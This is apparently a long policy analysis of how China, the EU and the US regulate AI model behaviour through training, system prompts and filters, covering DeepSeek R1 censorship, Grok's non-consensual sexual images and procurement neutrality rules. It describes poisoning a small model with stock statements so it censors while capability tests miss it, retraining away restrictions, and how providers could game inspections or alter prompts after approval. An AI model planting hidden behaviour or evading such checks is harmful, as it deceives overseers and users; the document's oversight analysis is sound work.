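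The standard also tests the trained layer far more strictly than the filter. Inspectors count how many of the model's answers are acceptable, but for detecting prohibited input, they check only that the documentation describes a mechanism. The standard sets no maximum miss rate or false positive rate for that mechanism, so a provider could comply with a long keyword list that catches little prohibited input.

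The sample sizes are reasonable. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers was 88% would reach 90% on a random sample of 1,000 questions only about 3% of the time. The source of the questions is a greater weakness, because the provider compiles the question bank, and the standard recommends using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then to retest it. A model could learn to handle the assessment questions and do worse on others. Government inspectors may also ask their own questions. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment report that special teams from the internet regulator audited models on politically sensitive queries.

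The refusal thresholds may explain why R1 gave stock statements much more often than it refused. The questions a model is required to answer must cover subjects such as China's political system, image, history and ethnic groups. A model would fail if it declined to discuss these subjects or if it gave prohibited answers, and an official statement avoids both problems. R1 came out before the final standard, so the standard itself cannot have caused the behavior, but it builds on a technical document that the same committee published in February 2024.

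Pan and Xu found some evidence that the rules changed the models' behavior. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in their study from before the rules took effect in August 2023, refused 10% of the questions in Chinese, while the later Chinese models refused between 32% and 60%. They warn that this does not prove cause and effect, partly because ChatGLM originated at a university. The regulator's own report on a 2025 enforcement campaign describes changes at more than one layer. BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, and other companies improved the classifiers that block sensitive content.

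Providers must repeat their internal assessment after every important update to the model, and inspectors check that records of it exist. The standard does not define "important", and it requires no new assessment when a provider changes only its prompt or its keyword list. In a note on its translation of the standard, CSET questions whether the stricter requirements can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

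China has turned a broad norm about what models may say into sample sizes, question counts and pass rates. Another government could use the same procedure for very different norms. The procedure works for China partly because its regulator can refuse to let a service open. Another state's inspectors would have that power over a foreign provider only if an agreement gave it to them.

### What open release does to each layer

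The weights DeepSeek publishes do not include its filters or system prompt. A developer can recommend a prompt, and CAISI used the recommended one when it ran V4 Pro, but any company that hosts the weights can write its own prompt and choose whether to add filters.

The Chinese standard requires models that run on users' own devices to include a filter module that checks answers against a keyword library, keeps logs and updates itself whenever the device goes online. This can work when a phone maker controls the software on its phones, but not when someone abroad downloads the bare weights of R1 and runs them with other software.

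Open release makes some inspections easier because an inspector can download the weights and test them without the developer's permission or knowledge. The developer cannot silently update the inspector's copy, and the results stay valid for every identical copy. But the developer also cannot repair those copies. If DeepSeek had made a mistake like OpenAI's with GPT-4o, it could have replaced the model in its own app within a day, but people who had downloaded the faulty weights could have kept using them.

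Training a restriction into the weights also carries one country's norms into others. Liu and colleagues argue that such a restriction, unlike one in the provider's service, applies wherever the model runs. A school in Brazil that runs R1 on its own computers, without DeepSeek's filter, could still receive China's official position on Taiwan, although no Brazilian law requires it.

The school could also use a version that someone else has retrained. Perplexity, an American AI search company, trained R1 further to remove its political restrictions and published the result as R1-1776. When Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions to R1-1776 through Perplexity's API, it gave no stock statements or refusals of the kinds they had found in R1.

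Retraining may have made R1-1776's answers less accurate. The researchers compared its answers to 600 of the questions with full answers they had managed to get from the original R1. GPT-4.1 judged the original more accurate in 58.17% of cases, and OpenAI's o3 in 62.5%. In one answer, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. The figures are rough because both judges were language models, but they suggest that retraining can remove a restriction and reduce accuracy on the same subjects, which a check of only whether the model answers would not detect.

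Naseh and colleagues say academic researchers cannot afford to retrain a model as large as R1, but a well-funded company clearly can, and therefore so can a state. Smaller models are cheaper to change. In the same study, they also trained a small Qwen model to censor by adding stock statements about Taiwan to 1,000 training examples. With 30 such statements, the model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its mathematics and science scores barely fell, so an ordinary capability test would not have revealed the change. The censorship also spread to sensitive subjects that the added statements did not cover.

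A disposition can also be lost without anyone trying to remove it. DeepSeek trained its own small models on R1's output, but they censored almost nothing, perhaps because few of the 800,000 training examples involved politics. An inspector who tests R1 therefore learns little about whether models derived from it inherit its restrictions, lose them or acquire new ones.

Some researchers have tried to make trained restrictions survive later retraining. One approach simulates that retraining during the developer's own training and favors weights that keep the restriction afterwards. These defences have withstood the retraining their designers tried, but other researchers have broken some of them by changing ordinary settings such as the learning rate. Another approach keeps dangerous material out of the pre-training data so the model never learns it. This has held up better in some tests, but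 a user can still supply the missing information in the prompt, and someone with enough data and computing power can teach it to the model.

Leaving knowledge out of a model suits a norm against help with biological weapons better than a norm of political neutrality. A chatbot that compares parties without recommending one has to know what the parties propose, and a model with that knowledge can learn to recommend one. When the weights are open, a norm like neutrality depends on whoever hosts or retrains the model as well as on the original developer, so an agreement that bound only DeepSeek would not have covered Perplexity.

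## Grok's image tool and the EU ban on sexual images made without consent

In 2026, the European Union banned AI systems that make sexual abuse material involving children or intimate images of real people without their consent. Lawmakers wrote the ban after people had used Grok to make such images on a large scale. The ban defines a forbidden result and lets providers decide in which layer to prevent it, whereas China's standard sets separate tests for training data, answers and refusals.

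### The images and the January repairs

Grok gained a picture-editing feature in late December 2025, according to *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026). Users of X could give the chatbot a photo of a real person and a short instruction, and Grok would return an altered version. Many used it to undress women and children in photos. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reported that researchers had found the tool producing thousands of sexualized images an hour without the subjects' consent. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

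By January 9, 2026, xAI had limited image generation to paying subscribers. Lawmakers and victims called this insulting and ineffective, because subscribers could still make the same images. On January 14, X announced a block on editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The announcement, quoted by the German broadcaster DW, also introduced a block based on the user's country (a geoblock) on generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

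The table lists these repairs and a later one in Britain. The layers are inferences, because xAI did not disclose how the blocks worked.

| Repair | Where it applied | Probable layer |
|---|---|---|
| Payment limit, by January 9 | The Grok account on X; other surfaces unclear | None of the three; software checks the account |
| Block on editing photos, January 14 | The Grok account on X, for all users | Filter or system prompt; retraining is possible but less likely |
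| Geoblock on generating images, January 14 | The Grok account and "Grok in X", in some countries | Filter or system prompt, switched on by country |
| Block on pornographic content, reported October 14 | The standalone Grok service, for users in the UK | Filter or system prompt, switched on by country |

The geoblocks must rely on software outside the model, because a model's weights contain no information about where a user is. That software checks the location and then applies a filter or adds an instruction. It is less clear how the editing block works, since X described it only as "technological measures". A classifier could have checked the request, the uploaded photo or the finished picture. Retraining is unlikely because the fix came so soon after the outcry, though xAI may have retrained the image model later.

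The problem may also go back to training. Vergnolle cites accusations that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material, and a legal complaint alleging that it lacked "industry-standard guardrails". If the accusation about training is true, a filter could block the resulting images without removing what the model had learned.

### One provider, several surfaces

The January fixes did not cover every way of using Grok equally. The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports suggesting that the editing block was not yet working on X a day after the announcement. A week later, BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026) relayed a Politico report that the changes did not apply to Grok's built-in assistant.

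That report seems to conflict with X's statement, which included "Grok in X" in the geoblock. The wording of the two measures may explain the difference. The editing block covered only the Grok account, which answers people in public posts. The geoblock also covered the assistant inside X, but only in countries where the images were illegal. Someone in a country without such a law might still have been able to edit a photo through the assistant. X's statement as quoted does not name the countries, and it is unclear whether either block applied to API customers.

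CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reported on October 14 that SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, had since stopped UK users from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content on the standalone Grok service. The company had also barred companion characters such as "Ani" from sexually explicit conversations, a change it could have made in the characters' system prompts. CNA added that Reuters had found Grok still making sexualized images of people even when the user wrote that those people had not consented.

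An inspector who tested only the Grok account could have missed all of this, and X's own risk reports would not have helped much. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports so far assessed Grok. She distinguishes three variants of Grok and argues that X should have included them all, because each is either part of X or a system related to it. One of the reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

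### What the EU bans

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and adds bans that took effect on December 2, 2026. The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, traces the bans to the negotiating positions of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi objects that lawmakers rushed the bans through, although the AI Act already had a procedure for adding them.

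Seck and Maier point out that the Digital Services Act can address sexual images made without consent only when someone shares them on an online platform. The Act would not cover a picture that someone makes in a standalone app and keeps or sends privately.

Under the new rule, a provider may not offer a system in the EU if either of these is true:

- making the forbidden images is the system's "intended purpose";
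- the system's design, training or features make them a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards".

An app sold for undressing people in photos meets the first condition. Grok is a general assistant, so it would more likely fall under the second. Its provider would then need safeguards that reliably prevent such images, account for foreseeable misuse, and correct observed or reported misuse.

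A general system can therefore produce a forbidden image without its provider breaking the law. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's negotiators, called the measure "an outright ban" on undressing apps. In *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026), Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority said it was "not a strict prohibition". The prohibition is strict for the specialized apps but not for chatbots such as Grok.

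The ban also applies to deployers, the people or organizations that use a system, but only if they use it for the purpose of making such images. A design studio that generates one by accident does not break the ban, even if its software lacks proper safeguards.

The ban covers realistic depictions, made without explicit consent, of an identifiable adult's intimate parts or of that adult in sexually explicit activity. The preamble excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people if no intimate parts show. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that the Grok images behind the outcry included one of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. The ban would probably not cover that picture, whereas X's January block explicitly covered bikinis. Images of children come under a separate definition in an older EU directive.

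### Safeguards in every layer

The operative article does not require a safeguard in any particular layer. The preamble, which guides interpretation, gives examples that a provider could use:

- in training, cleaning the data and teaching the model to refuse;
- in the prompt, "safe prompt design";
- in filters, checks on the user's request and on the output;
- outside the model and its filters, limits on use, detection of abuse, and a way for people to report images.

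Under the preamble, such measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. They must also withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them that don't require significant technical modification. X's restriction to paying subscribers would by itself be weak evidence of adequacy, since a subscriber could still get the same picture with the same photo and request.

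The provider could satisfy the ban with a geoblock and leave the tool unrestricted elsewhere, because the ban concerns systems offered or used in the EU. But the provider would have to consider users who disguise their location with a virtual private network, an easy and foreseeable workaround. Pictures made abroad could still reach Europeans through X, where the Digital Services Act would apply.

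The ban is harder to apply to image models with public weights, which come without the developer's filter, as DeepSeek's R1 does. The article does not specify whether removing a filter counts as a significant technical modification. If removal doesn't count, developers of open models would have to rely mainly on training. The preamble allows the duty to correct misuse to depend on how a system was released, so less may be expected of a developer that can't recall downloaded copies than of one that runs a website.

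### Guidance and first enforcement

The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and is accepting comments until January 8, 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). They will supplement its earlier guidelines on prohibited AI practices. The Commission describes those earlier guidelines as non-binding and says that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Providers that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, and people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

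On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps. It made these requests under the Digital Services Act rather than the new ban, and Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* notes that they do not imply a breach. The Commission did not send a request to X, which it was already investigating over Grok under the same act. Vergnolle wrote on December 3 as if that case was still undecided.

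UA.News, relaying Politico, reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the regulators that the AI Act requires, and eleven other countries had only temporary ones.

National regulators share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office. The AI Office handles systems whose provider and underlying model developer belong to the same company group, as well as systems built into very large platforms. Both the standalone Grok service and Grok inside X should therefore come under it. It can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. Under the regulation, the examination of a system built into a platform starts with the platform's own risk assessment, but X's three reports would have given inspectors nothing to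 start from in Grok's case.

Britain's experience suggests that such cases can take a long time. Its media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X in January and had reached no finding by mid-October. It had examined how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report such content and how X moderated it. Even a full answer about these platform procedures would not establish which layer of Grok had failed.

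### Checking a result instead of a layer

The EU rule governs results, so a provider has the same obligations whether it puts the safeguard in the system prompt or in a filter. If the EU had instead required a particular line in Grok's system prompt, xAI could have complied even if the line had no effect on its image model or was missing from another Grok product. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, told Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that he expects the rule at least to force large companies to think more about protective measures.

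Inspectors have to test every configuration people can use. Suppose they test Vergnolle's three variants of Grok with free and paid accounts in all 27 member states, which makes 3 × 2 × 27 = 162 configurations. If none of 300 forbidden requests gets through in a configuration, that is enough to support a claim that its failure rate is at most 1%. Sending 300 requests to each configuration would take 48,600 requests in total, and a change to the filter could make the results obsolete the next day.

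Inspectors could run fewer tests if the provider showed that all surfaces send their images through the same filter. They would test that filter thoroughly, then run a smaller sample of tests on each surface to confirm that the filter is active there. They should still test both editing and generation, because X's January measures treated the two differently. The provider would have to report changes to the filter, the image model and the software that connects them, so inspectors know when to repeat the tests.

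The tests raise legal problems. For images of adults, inspectors can use photos of volunteers who have agreed to the test and tell the chatbot that the person has not consented. For child sexual abuse material, a test that got past the safeguards would create illegal content. The regulation's preamble accepts compliance testing as a legitimate reason to generate such material, but only where national law provides a defence. Inspectors in one member state may therefore be able to run a test that would be a crime in another.

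The results are also hard to interpret because the regulation sets no maximum failure rate. The Chinese standard's fixed pass rates are crude, but they let a provider know whether it has passed. What counts as "reasonable and adequate" depends on what other providers can do and will change as their methods improve. This keeps the law from locking in an outdated technique, but two regulators could disagree about whether the same failure rate is low enough.

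A forbidden picture from Grok would therefore start a case under the second condition. To establish a breach, inspectors would need to know how easily others could reproduce the picture, which safeguards were running in the app or interface that produced it, how often they failed and how quickly the provider responded to reports. Most of that evidence is in the provider's filter settings, test results and change logs, so inspectors would have to examine the layers when something goes wrong, even if the rule lets the provider choose which layer to use.

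## The US purchasing rule on unbiased AI

The United States requires political neutrality only of language models sold to federal agencies. Like the EU's ban on sexual images, the rule lets providers choose which layer to implement it in, but agencies can ask vendors for documents about every layer before buying.

### The order and the memo

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on July 23, 2025. Under the official text, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), agencies may buy only language models developed in accordance with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

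- **Truth-seeking:** a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas", and developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs.

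The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such a dogma. Its examples of bias include a model that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them.

The neutrality principle has an exception for judgments that users ask for or can readily see, so vendors can meet its transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. A vendor whose system prompt openly favored one party might claim this exception, but its model would probably still fail the requirement to be a neutral tool.

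The White House budget office issued its instructions to agencies in memo M-26-04 on December 11, 2025. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Office of Management and Budget, 2025), repeats the two principles without mentioning diversity, equity and inclusion. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must put compliance terms in every new solicitation or order for a language model. They should also add the terms to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before using an option to extend a contract.

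National security systems are exempt, though the budget office encourages agencies to apply the memo to them where they can. The requirements are also optional for models that agencies get under free open-source licenses. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office decides otherwise. *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that the memo mainly requires vendors to provide information and does not ban any particular model.

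The memo directs agencies to make the relevant requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. One biased answer would not normally lead to termination. Under the order, if an agency terminates the contract after giving the vendor a reasonable period to fix the problem, the vendor must pay the cost of taking the model out of service.

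### What a vendor has to disclose

Agencies must request four things from every vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, which distinguishes appropriate from inappropriate uses;
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes matters such as training, risks and test scores;
- tutorials or guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox.

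This list doesn't include the system prompt. The memo also largely lets vendors decide how detailed the cards are. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors aren't asked for the sources of their training data or told which tests a card should report. She notes that xAI's card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias".

An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it, for example when the public will use the model. Sorted by layer, the optional requests are:

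- **Training:** steps that affect the factual accuracy of outputs, and any training or development outside the United States.
- **System prompt:** instructions on how to respond, especially when information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation.
- **Filters:** the types of output that filters restrict.
- **Evaluations:** the results and methods of bias tests, benchmark scores, and the use of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad outputs.
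- **Third-party modifications:** any classifiers, prompts, fine-tuning or filters added by a vendor that did not develop the model itself.

Agencies may also ask about tools that let them add their own instructions or compare outputs, and about any change made to comply with another government's regulations. A company that adjusted its model for the EU's image ban, or for a future agreement between states, might therefore have to tell an American agency.

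The request about filters covers the types of restricted output but not thresholds or error rates, so a vendor could answer it fully without revealing how often its filter fails. Under the memo, agencies should also avoid, "where practicable", requiring vendors to disclose model weights. A vendor could still run a test of the model alone on its own servers, but the memo includes no request for one.

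Many agencies buy models through resellers or as part of other software. A reseller's disclosures depend on the developer's cooperation, so the company that signs the contract may know little about how the model was trained.

### Checking one vendor's claim

Suppose a vendor offers a chatbot for an agency's public website. The vendor says the model is neutral and supplies a system prompt with the line "Treat political questions even-handedly and do not favor any party." Because of its training, the model still tends to write stronger arguments for one party's tax policies than for the other's. After winning the contract, the vendor deletes the line from the prompt.

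| Item | Does every vendor supply it? | Would it reveal the trained tendency? | Would it reveal the prompt change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use policy and user guides | Yes | No | No |
| Model card | Yes, or a system or data card | Only if the developer tested for it and reported the result | No |
| System prompt | On request | No | Only if the agency gets the new version |
| Information about training | On request | Perhaps, if the developer knows the cause | No |
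| Bias evaluations | On request | Yes, if the questions cover tax policy | Only if someone repeats them afterwards |
| User reports | Every vendor must accept them | Only if users notice the tendency | Only if users notice a difference |

A bias evaluation is the most likely of these to reveal the tendency. The memo's example is a test with prompt pairs, in which the tester makes matching requests from opposite political sides. One request might be for the best case for a tax cut and the other for the best case against it. If a judge compares 200 such pairs, a neutral model should produce the stronger answer for each side about 100 times, with a standard deviation of:

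√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7

A result of 120 to 80 would be almost three standard deviations from an even split, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The judge could also be biased, so the agency should have people of different political views check a sample. A website visitor who saw only one of the two answers would have nothing to compare it with.

The agency also needs to know whether the vendor ran the test with the system prompt. If the line about even-handedness compensates for the tendency, the product could legitimately pass and then fail once the line is gone. Testing with and without the prompt would reveal this dependence in advance. Agencies can at least find out which configuration the vendor tested by requesting the test method.

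The later edit is harder to detect. A footnote in the memo says agencies should consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds "new AI enhancements, features, or components". The vendor could reasonably argue that deleting a sentence is none of these. To catch the deletion reliably, the agency would need a contract term requiring notice of prompt edits, or would have to repeat the paired test regularly.

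The vendor could also write a neutral prompt for government customers and a different one for its public chatbot, since the rule applies only to federal purchases.

### Whether a prompt is evidence of neutrality

Neumann and colleagues argue that judging a system by its prompt certifies what the developer intended rather than how the system performs. Experiments on prompt reliability have found that a prompt's effect varies with the model, the task and the wording. A provider could therefore pass a review with well-written instructions that its model doesn't follow.

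They also object that the required terms are ambiguous. "Truth-seeking" might mean that a model should cite sources, separate fact from opinion, reject false premises or present contested evidence. A reviewer who approves an instruction to be truthful understands the word as a person would, while the model responds to statistical patterns from its training. A dishonest provider could also write a prompt that satisfies the reviewer, then steer the model by other means, such as fine-tuning or code hidden in the prompt.

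This criticism clearly applies to an agency that judges neutrality by the prompt and doesn't request bias evaluations, which are optional under the memo. It applies less to the ban on *intentionally* encoding partisan judgments, because the agency also has to establish the developer's intent. A line telling the model to favor one party would be strong evidence of a violation, but a neutral prompt would be weak evidence of compliance, since the developer could have trained the same judgment into the model.

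Defenders of the memo can reply that it also provides for evidence of how a product performs. An agency can request bias tests and their methods, and users can report bad outputs while the product is in service. An agency that used both would do much of what Neumann and colleagues recommend, since they accept prompts as supporting evidence and want regulators to evaluate outputs.

The strength of that reply depends on how reliable the tests and reports are. The tests are optional, and the vendor runs them. Hickok points out that an earlier budget office memo on buying AI requires independent evaluation, while M-26-04 does not mention it for language models. She adds that companies can tune their systems to do well on popular benchmarks. She also objects that complaints go to the vendor, which has an interest in dismissing them. M-26-04 partly addresses this last objection by requiring agencies'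 policies to include a process for staff to report violations, but it does not specify who receives those reports or what must happen next.

### The Energy Department's clause

Agencies have had to fill these gaps in their own contracts. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), an instruction to its contracting officers dated May 8, contains a ready-made clause. The clause applies to purchases in which an AI system or language model is a predominant part, but not to the management and operating contracts under which outside organizations run the department's laboratories.

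The clause puts more weight on how a system performs than the executive order does. Unless a user asks for a particular perspective, the system's default answers must not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint. A tendency that arose by accident in training could therefore breach the contract. This wording can conflict with truth-seeking, because a model that correctly rejects a false claim disadvantages the viewpoint of people who believe it.

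Contractors must test for systematic bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and give the department summary results on request. They must recheck compliance every year unless the department sets a different schedule. If a contractor fails to fix a violation in the time allowed, the department can withhold payment, suspend functions of the system or pursue termination.

The rule is weaker on system prompts. Contractors must give advance notice of material changes to the model's architecture, training data sources, safety policies or content-moderation settings if the changes are likely to affect neutrality, factual accuracy or safety. This list does not mention system prompts, which appear only among the information the department can request. In the example above, the vendor could argue that the deleted line was not a "safety policy", and the department might not discover the change until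 the next annual check.

### Three versions of the GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, published two drafts in 2026 before issuing a final clause. The first, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply with the principles. It gave the government the right to run its own benchmarks at any time on the system "as deployed and configured for government users".

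The March draft also prohibited the system from refusing requests because of a vendor's discretionary policies, but exempted vendors from having to retrain the model or change its weights. A vendor might therefore have had to remove a filter or a line in the system prompt but could have kept a refusal trained into the weights. GSA dropped this prohibition in June.

The June draft was stricter in other respects. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the draft would have required contractors to "ensure" compliance, without the qualification about commercial efforts. The draft also listed ways ideological bias might enter a system, including training data selection, fine-tuning, system prompts and retrieval (in which software looks up documents and adds them to the model's input). This version came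 closest to naming the layers in the obligation itself.

Industry objected, and the clause that GSA issued on September 28 is much looser. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) says that GSA removed the express ban on introducing bias by these routes. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when answering factual questions. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause became mandatory on October 19 for new GSA solicitations in which a language model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes into or comes out of the model.

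GSA kept the government's right to test models. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend use of the model at any time. Hickok had called for tests that did not depend on the vendor, and the government can run them if it uses this right. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed testing for bias but said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Officials could use such a vague term to reject a model for opinions they dislike.

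Contractors must also report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias or makes the model less truthful. Unlike the Energy Department's notice requirement, this one depends on the effect of a change, so it could cover a prompt edit. But a vendor that deleted the line about even-handedness without testing the result might not know it had anything to report. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that a company that builds on someone else's model may also depend on the developer to tell it about changes.

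### Enforcement against vendors

The government's handling of Grok is an early indication of how strictly it will enforce the principles. A coalition that included Hickok's organization warned the budget office that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its "white genocide" replies among other evidence. Hickok wrote in March 2026 that the administration had taken no action and was expanding its use of Grok. xAI had signed an 18-month contract in September 2025, before the memo came out, so an agency could leave out the new terms if it judged that changing the contract was impracticable and did not extend it.

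The financial penalty may also be small. GSA's final clause caps a contractor's liability for the cost of removing a model at 25% of the affected order's value. Under its contract, xAI offered Grok for $0.42 per agency. If an order at that price came under the new clause, xAI would owe at most about 11 cents in removal costs, so the risk of losing future government business would be a much stronger reason to comply.

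## The EU Code of Practice and the duty to hand over system prompts

American agencies may ask a vendor for its system prompt but are not required to. In the European Union, companies that sign the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) promise to give the prompt to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for AI models. This promise applies only to the most capable models, and the Code doesn't specify which prompt companies must provide.

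### Whom the chapter covers

The AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Developers have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. According to Chan, a model falls into this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Code's safety chapter covers only these models. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that an open license does not exempt a developer from the extra duties.

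Signing the Code is voluntary. The law firm UGGC Avocats, in *A Look Back At The Controversial Publication* (2025), describes the benefit of signing as a presumption of compliance with the Act, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, and under guidelines that Chan quotes, the Commission expects it to explain how its own measures comply, for example by comparing them with the Code's. The Code therefore matters even for Meta, which refused to sign in July 2025.

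Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other risks, and the Code's examples include intimate images made without consent, which the EU now bans separately. Recommending political parties is not on the list, though using a chatbot to steer millions of voters might count as harmful manipulation.

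### What Measure 7.1 requires

Before releasing a model, a signatory must write a Model Report for the AI Office. Under Measure 7.1, point 4, the report must specify how the company intends the model to operate, by:

- specifying the principles the model should follow;
- stating how the model should prioritize different kinds of principles and instructions;
- listing topics on which it should refuse instructions;
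- providing the system prompt.

For a norm against helping with biological weapons, a company might state the rule, explain whether it takes priority over a request from someone who claims to work in a laboratory, list the subjects the model should refuse, and attach the system prompt.

The Code does not specify how detailed the principles must be. Chan argues that they need every detail that could significantly affect systemic risk. For example, he considers a rule against helping people obtain such weapons ambiguous because it leaves unclear whether the model may give general facts about them. He applies the same test to conflicts between principles. OpenAI's Model Spec has more than 30 principles, and he estimates that pairs of them could conflict in more than 800 ways. Counting each pair once, 30 principles give only 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs, still far too many to describe one by one.

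The duty to provide the system prompt has no exception for lines unrelated to systemic risk. The AI Office would therefore receive a line about voting even if the company saw no reason to mention voting elsewhere in its report.

The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except any that national security law requires. The public may get much less, because signatories have to publish only a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company can therefore comply fully and still keep its prompts secret from everyone except the AI Office.

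The AI Office may also not receive the system prompt until up to three weeks after people start using the product. If the Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can send an interim report and delay the full one by up to 15 business days. The interim report must justify the release and describe any material change in the risk landscape, but it doesn't have to include the prompt.

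### Which system prompt a signatory must provide

Measure 7.1 refers to "the system prompt", as if each model had only one, but Grok 4 had different prompts for its chat assistant and its API. Chan, of the research organization GovAI, concludes that signatories must provide the prompts for all of their own AI systems that use the model, such as a website, a mobile app and an API. His interpretation appeared in a policy brief that was not formally peer reviewed, and it does not bind the AI Office.

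He gives two reasons. One is that the report is meant to let the AI Office assess whether a company's safeguards suit the risks. Grok 4's chat prompt called for a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on certain political questions, but its API prompt did not. A regulator who saw only the chat prompt could wrongly assume that API customers had the same protection against manipulation.

Chan's other reason comes from the Code's preamble, where signatories recognize that they should consider the software around a model, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. He treats the specification as one of the measures that must take this software into account. If both arguments fail, he suggests that the AI Office could request the prompts under Measure 10.1, which requires signatories to keep a detailed description of how the model fits into AI systems. This option is weaker because a company might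 describe its prompts instead of providing their text.

Chan's argument from purpose is persuasive, because a company that could choose a single prompt to hand over could choose its most cautious one. Still, the Code's drafters could easily have written "all system prompts", and a signatory could defend a narrower reading.

Chan thinks the duty generally excludes prompts written by downstream developers, the businesses that build products on someone else's model. A signatory can't foresee those prompts before it releases the model. A downstream developer also may not count as the provider of a model with systemic risk, and so would have little reason to sign the Code. Excluding these prompts is sensible for the signatory but leaves a gap. If a news site built a voting assistant on a signatory's API and told it to favor one party, the Model Report would not include that instruction.

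The Code's definition of a system prompt covers the "instructions, guidelines, and contextual information" that a model gets before an interaction with a user begins. This seems broad enough to include tool descriptions. The Future of Life Institute, citing Willison, reports that the prompts Anthropic publishes lack these descriptions. The Code lets signatories provide a specification through a link, but a link to those published prompts alone would probably be incomplete. Text that software inserts mid-conversation arguably falls outside the definition.

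### Checking that the prompt is in use

Chan argues that the submitted prompts must match those in use, and warns that routine updates or unauthorized edits could cause differences. He proposes that the AI Office consider three checks:

- asking signatories whether the submitted prompts are up to date;
- looking for prompts that outsiders have extracted from the products, while remembering that they may be unreliable;
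- requesting documents on any process the company has for preventing unauthorized changes.

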